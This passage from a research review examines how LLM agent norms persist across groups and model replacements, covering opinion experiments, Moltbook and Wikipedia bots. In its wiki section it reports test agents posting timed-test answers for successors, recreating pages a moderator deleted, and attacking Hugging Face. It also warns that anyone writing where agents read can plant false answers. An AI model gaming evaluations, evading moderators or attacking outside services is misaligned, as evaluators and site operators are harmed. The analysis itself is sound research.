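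More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. To test the formula, the researchers started groups of 50 agents with 95% on the disfavoured side. It correctly predicted for which pairs the groups would stay there and for which they would recover.

They also added committed agents temporarily and then removed them. With Gemma, 35 committed agents permanently moved a group of 50 from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect, because the bias was too strong for the group to stay with the new opinion after they were removed. The ordinary agents had no memory of the intervention. Its effect lasted through the list of current opinions, which each agent read before choosing.

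"Misalignment" in the title means that a group departs from the opinion it would reach from an even split. For many of the pairs, neither opinion is correct. The agents had to answer without explanation, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, and couldn't see their own earlier view. An agent that can remember why it held an opinion may be harder to sway. Changing the wording of the prompt preserved the S-shaped curve but moved some pairs across the limit.

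### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the naming game again in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* to study the effect of group size. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five encounters. With these probabilities, they could simulate groups of many thousands of agents without calling the model again.

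Interaction could strengthen a preference, create one or reverse it. Single agents of all four models had almost the same tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". For another pair of words, 60% of GPT-4o groups of three settled on the same word, rising to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so small asymmetries in how agents react to their history decide it. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

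A pilot with ten assistants could therefore suggest that either of two habits might catch on, even if one of them would always win among 200. In the same study's analysis of very large groups, agreement on either word is stable for some pairs of words, so a new model that inherited the less likely word could keep it. For other pairs, agreement on only one word is stable, and a new model that inherited the other word would drop it even if every agent began with a memory full of it.

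Results differ on whether conformity itself gets stronger or weaker as groups grow. In the experiment with meaningless letters, β usually fell in larger groups. In the later experiment with real opinions, β stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink, so larger groups were at least as easy to trap. The later experiment used newer models, which may explain the difference.

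### Chains and pairs

All this depends on newcomers being able to see, or at least meet, many others. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), by Perez and colleagues, studies the opposite case, in which each model receives a text from one predecessor, rewrites it and passes the result on. Small changes in the same direction add up, and texts drift towards forms typical of the model, which the researchers call attractors. The theory of iterated learning predicts the same drift towards what learners already expect.

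The formula with a bias shows how much it can matter that newcomers see more agents. Suppose that successors lean against a norm, with β = 3 and *h* = −0.2, and that the formula also holds for an agent that sees only one predecessor. In a chain, about 0.8% of successors drop the norm per generation, and hardly any rediscover it. After eight generations 94% of chains still have it, but in the long run only 8% do. In a group of 200 where each newcomer sees everyone, about 99% of agents keep following the norm for a very long time.

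Agents left to themselves may not keep such a wide view. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated world ten times. Its fifty agents had fixed personalities, wrote their own memories and had no task. They could contact anyone on three social platforms. In all ten runs, almost everyone was in contact during the first hours, but after 65 hours the core of the network consisted of a few lasting pairs. Once a pair stopped talking, it had only a 1.4% chance per hour of starting again. Norms in such a population might survive or fail pair by pair, with no visible majority to correct them.

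No agent left these worlds, but the researchers swapped memories or personality prompts between agents. Either swap moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and swapping memories had slightly more effect. An agent restarted inside a running world with another agent's accumulated state behaved like that agent from its next turn. This is encouraging for the use of hand-over notes when agents are replaced, but donor and recipient ran on the same model, and a new model might respond differently to the same notes.

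### When conformity protects cooperation

The formula applies equally to good and bad norms. If β = 3 and newcomers arrive gradually, conformity can keep assistants holding back non-urgent work even though their model is slightly biased towards sending everything at once. Under the same conditions, it can keep sales agents charging high prices even though their model is biased towards undercutting.

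A model's bias towards one behaviour affects how many committed agents are needed to change what a group does. With β = 3 and a bias of 0.2, moving a group away from the behaviour the model favours takes about 56 committed agents for every 100 ordinary ones, but moving it back takes only about 15. A company whose model leans towards restraint could therefore bring a group back to restraint by giving a fixed rule to a small number of assistants. If the model leans towards defection, the same small number of committed defectors would be enough to end restraint.

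Replacing many agents at once has a similar effect. Assume that newcomers make their first choice before seeing anyone else's, and so choose as if the group were evenly divided. With the same numbers, a group stuck on the behaviour it disfavours returns to the one it favours if more than about 45% of its agents are replaced on the same day. The company's 30% per quarter would not be enough, even in a single batch. A forced migration of every assistant to a new model would be enough, and it would remove a norm the new model leans against, whether that norm was harmful or cooperative.

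Cooperation is harder to preserve than the conventions and opinions in these experiments, because an agent that cooperates gives up some of its own payoff. In the naming game, an agent that follows the convention earns more than one that breaks it, and in the opinion experiments agents lose nothing by either choice. If the loss from cooperating acts like a stronger bias against the norm, conformity can offset it only up to the limit. Selection would add to the pressure against cooperation.

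It is still unclear how far a cost shifts the bias. The models in Huynh and colleagues' catastrophe game reacted strongly to their partners and hardly at all to the stakes, which suggests that the shift could be small for some models. But a model can react to its partners without imitating them. Researchers could test this directly by charging agents for supporting one of the two opinions, raising the charge step by step and recording the level at which the majority no longer holds.

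## What has been observed among deployed agents

Experimenters decide how often they replace agents, but most users of deployed agents depend on the developers' retirement schedules. The names of many models include a date close to their release, so the tables that Anthropic and OpenAI publish show roughly how long each one stays in service:

| | Date in name | Retirement | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
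| **Claude Opus 3** | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.7** | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| **Claude Opus 4** | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | July 2024 | January 2027 | 30 |
| **o3** | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| **GPT-5** | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| **GPT-5.1** | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |

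People who use a model through an app may have access to it for a much shorter time. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, after about four months, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Developers also release new models faster than they retire old ones. Anthropic seems to set each model's earliest possible retirement date a year after launch, which implies that it released five Opus models between February and September 2026. An assistant that uses Opus 4.5 until that model is retired in January 2027, then moves to Opus 5.5 as Anthropic recommends, will skip the four models in between.

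Prompts, memory files and accounts can outlast such a switch, but prompts stored by the provider can still disappear. OpenAI plans to shut down its reusable prompts on 30 November 2026 and has told customers to move the text into their own code. From January 2027, customers also won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform, so they will mostly have to keep their agents' norms as written text.

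Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), its agents get their beliefs, posting rules and continuity between sessions from text files that people write. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites a study in which behaviour depended mainly on one of these files and much less on feedback from other agents. Some agents are allowed to edit that file themselves, and the paper mentions cases in which their personalities drifted as a result. When an agent's model is replaced, the new model can therefore inherit an exact copy of a file that has changed a good deal since a person wrote it.

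### Notes on a public wiki

The fullest record of deployed agents learning from their predecessors comes from a few small German wikis. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used them to leave notes for each other, which their developers had not intended. Each agent answered a series of timed questions, and the test deleted its working environment after the last one. Agents further along wrote down the questions and their answers so that others with the same task could prepare. Four independent researchers published an account of the episode in September, with every edit that the wiki's operator could recover. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*.

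De Marzo and colleagues analysed the 1,201 usernames that had edited at least one page about a test question. The median username was active for two hours. The median page lasted about fifteen days, some 180 times as long, before a volunteer moderator deleted it. The agents remembered nothing from earlier tests, so a convention could outlast the agents that started it only if it was recorded on the pages.

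Newcomers had to decide where to write, what to call themselves and how to word their notes. In all three decisions, the probability that they chose an option was close to its share of what they could see.

Newcomers who added to an existing page tended to choose one that had been edited recently. A page with a fifth of the last 100 edits, for example, attracted about a fifth of these newcomers. Recent visibility mattered more than popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, those with ten recent edits were eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as those with one. Usernames followed short-lived fashions. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", so did about two in ten new ones, but older names had little influence. About two of the five most common name parts changed each day.

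To study wording, De Marzo and his coauthors compared 17 pairs of competing forms. The slope in the table is how much a newcomer's probability of using a form rose with that form's share of the page. A slope of 1 means exactly proportional copying. The error rate is the combined probability that newcomers use a form when the page shows only the other one.

| | Example | Slope | Error rate | First writer's form after 20 uses | After 100 uses |
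|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Names coined on the wiki** | "R4" or "#4" for round four | 0.94 | 9% | 89% | 84% |
| **Near-synonyms** | "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.79 | 23% | 77% | 69% |
| **Typographic habits** | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.86 | 28% | 74% | 65% |

The last two columns follow from the paper's copying rule if errors are equally common in both directions. They show why the first writer sets the convention. The second writer sees only the first writer's form and usually copies it, so the third usually sees two examples of the same form, and later writers see more. Old text stays on the page, so each error is soon a small part of what newcomers see. If each writer saw only the previous note, the twentieth would have a 58% chance of using the first writer's coined name. A log that keeps old entries should therefore preserve a convention better than a chain of hand-over notes.

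Bad conventions would persist equally well. De Marzo and his coauthors warn that anyone who can write where the agents read can plant procedures or false answers without access to the models. The agents paid most attention to the page they were on. In 348 cases, one form was more common on the page, while the other was more common in recent uses elsewhere. Newcomers followed the page in 72% of these cases.

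Three simple models reproduce much of this. In the first, a newcomer creates a page 26% of the time and otherwise picks one at random from the last 100 edits. This model has 2.8% of pages attracting at least twenty usernames, compared with 3.1% on the wiki. The second is the neutral copying model, with 7% of name parts newly invented. It produces 252 different parts, compared with the 256 the agents used. The third applies the copying rule to wording. The paper counts one free parameter per model, but the third also has two fitted error rates for each of the 17 pairs, so its good fit is less impressive.

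In the laboratory experiments with lists of opinions, by contrast, most models chose the majority opinion more often than its share of the list. If deployed agents copy a behavior in proportion to how common it is, as they did on the wiki, conformity will protect their norms less than those experiments suggest.

### How far to trust the wiki record

Usernames don't correspond exactly to agents, because an agent could rename itself and several could use the same generic name. Nobody logged what the agents read, so the analysis shows that visible text predicts what they wrote but doesn't show that they read that text.

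Agents with the same task may also have chosen the same words independently. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) built a small version of the wiki in which copies of a model took a quiz and each copy knew only some of the answers. With Qwen3-8B, 51% of the copies' page titles repeated the question's wording. Some of the apparent copying of names on the real wiki may have a similar explanation. For example, "OECD" became popular in usernames on 20 June, and the OECD was also one of the sources for the test questions. Names coined on the wiki are better evidence of copying, because agents seldom used them without having seen them.

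*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, first found highly significant coordination between agents, but only because its program had discarded all pairs of edits by the same agent. After that mistake was corrected, edits by one agent to the same page clustered together more than chance would predict, mostly because individual agents were building long lists of links. The agents did communicate, however. About 32% of edits contained words typical of messages to others, and 53 usernames recreated pages that the moderator had deleted.

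Murtuza also found that pages received fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, and suggested that deletion discouraged the agents. But agents typically stopped writing on a page after about an hour, so edits would probably have fallen even without the deletions.

It is uncertain whether the notes count as cooperation that required a sacrifice. Writing one took some time during a timed test, but nobody has measured whether this lowered the writer's score. The investigators describe at least one agent that sacrificed its own performance to help another that had fallen behind. The agents also cooperated to defeat a test, and the moderator spent weeks cleaning up afterwards. Chassang sees a similar handover in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Later agents took over goals from an earlier agent's notes, along with its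 mistaken interpretation of the scoring.

The record is also incomplete. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by September. Much of it remained unconfirmed, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the activity on the German wiki.

### Would a different model use the notes?

Agents from one developer passed notes to each other on the wikis over a few weeks. Two experiments suggest that changing the model could stop notes from being passed on.

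In Tan and colleagues' quiz, copies could open a page only by guessing its exact title, and the prompt forbade them to share answers. On average across five models, copies found and used a missing answer in 17% of possible cases when two copies played, and in 56% when 128 did. When the researchers mixed copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B, sharing fell below the weighted average of the two models' separate groups, because the two models tended to choose different titles. A new assistant might likewise fail to find its predecessor's notes if the old model named them differently than the new one would. The real wiki's list of recent edits would reduce this problem, and a company could add a full index.

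Models also differ in whether they write notes at all. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave groups of five agents a message board while each worked on mathematical problems for its own score. The prompt mentioned the board but didn't tell the agents to cooperate. Groups of GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run and groups of GPT-6.1 Sol about 28. Groups of GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted none.

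OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna. Customers who follow this advice could end up with assistants that leave many notes or none, depending on which model they used before. An explicit instruction to keep a log would probably reduce this difference, but the experiment omitted one by design.

### Moltbook

On Moltbook, agents post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the platform's first 40 days. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when the collection ended. Some may have come back later, so this figure probably overstates how many left for good. Only 3.3% of the links from one agent to another were mutual, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms,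 and agents that rarely answer each other have little opportunity to reward or punish anyone.

The site itself kept a central set of rules for all its agents. Every thirty minutes, an agent could download the current checklist and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to the site's instructions, and concluded that hard constraints work but soft guidance does not.

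Their figures support the first half of this better than the second. When the site capped what agents could do in their first 24 hours, average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. But daily posts also fell by 48% after a later checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed. The same checklist told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, and the share of comments with an upvote barely rose, from 4.4% to 4.8%. So agents followed one unenforced instruction and mostly ignored another in the same file. There was no comparison group, so some of these changes may also have had other causes.

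In mid-February the site told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community. This rule resembled a cooperative norm because it asked agents to give up advertising for the benefit of everyone else. The daily number of cryptocurrency promotions fell by 83%, but total posts fell too, so the promotions' share of the community's posts dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The share fell further, to 15.1%, in the week before 25 February, then rose to 53.1% in the week after. In that second week the site also changed other rules and total posts more than doubled, so it is unclear whether agents stopped complying or new advertisers arrived.

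Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents developed norms of their own. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of enforcement. They also found that 92.5% of the communities with enough data covered every topic in roughly equal proportions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise found no robust socialisation.

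The studies measure different things, and agents could share a community's style of writing while ignoring its topic. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) has the longest record of the site, from January to the end of July, and supports the sceptics' view. It reports that the link between a community's identity and its content progressively weakened.

### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia's bots, much simpler programs that edit pages automatically, have a far longer history. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) studied the encyclopedia's first ten years in 13 languages. Over that decade, the average bot on the English edition undid other bots' edits 105 times, while the average human editor undid other people's edits about three times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years, which the paper described as conflict.

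Later that year, Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker examined what the bots had been doing and concluded that most of it was routine, often collaborative maintenance. For example, when editors rename an article, one bot may update the links that lead to it, and if they change the name back, another bot restores the old links. The second bot undoes the first one's edits, but both are working as intended. Logs of AI agents could be misread in the same way, because a count of refusals would not distinguish defection from punishment or from obedience to a new instruction.

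### The missing record

Nobody has yet published a record of agents following a cooperative norm that requires them to give something up from one generation of models to the next. The wiki episode lasted about four weeks, much less than the shortest model lifetime in the table, and its data identify agents only by username. Moltbook's agents were active while Anthropic released four new Opus models, but outsiders generally don't know which model an account runs on or when its owner switched. If cooperation fell after a switch, observers could not tell from observation alone whether the new model, a rewritten prompt or a heavier workload was responsible.

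The company with the shared allowance could find out by dividing its assistants into teams with separate allowances, moving a random half of the teams to the new model, and moving the rest two months later, with the same prompts and records throughout. It could then compare how many non-urgent jobs the two halves held until the evening. The company would have enough time to do this, because Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available ones.
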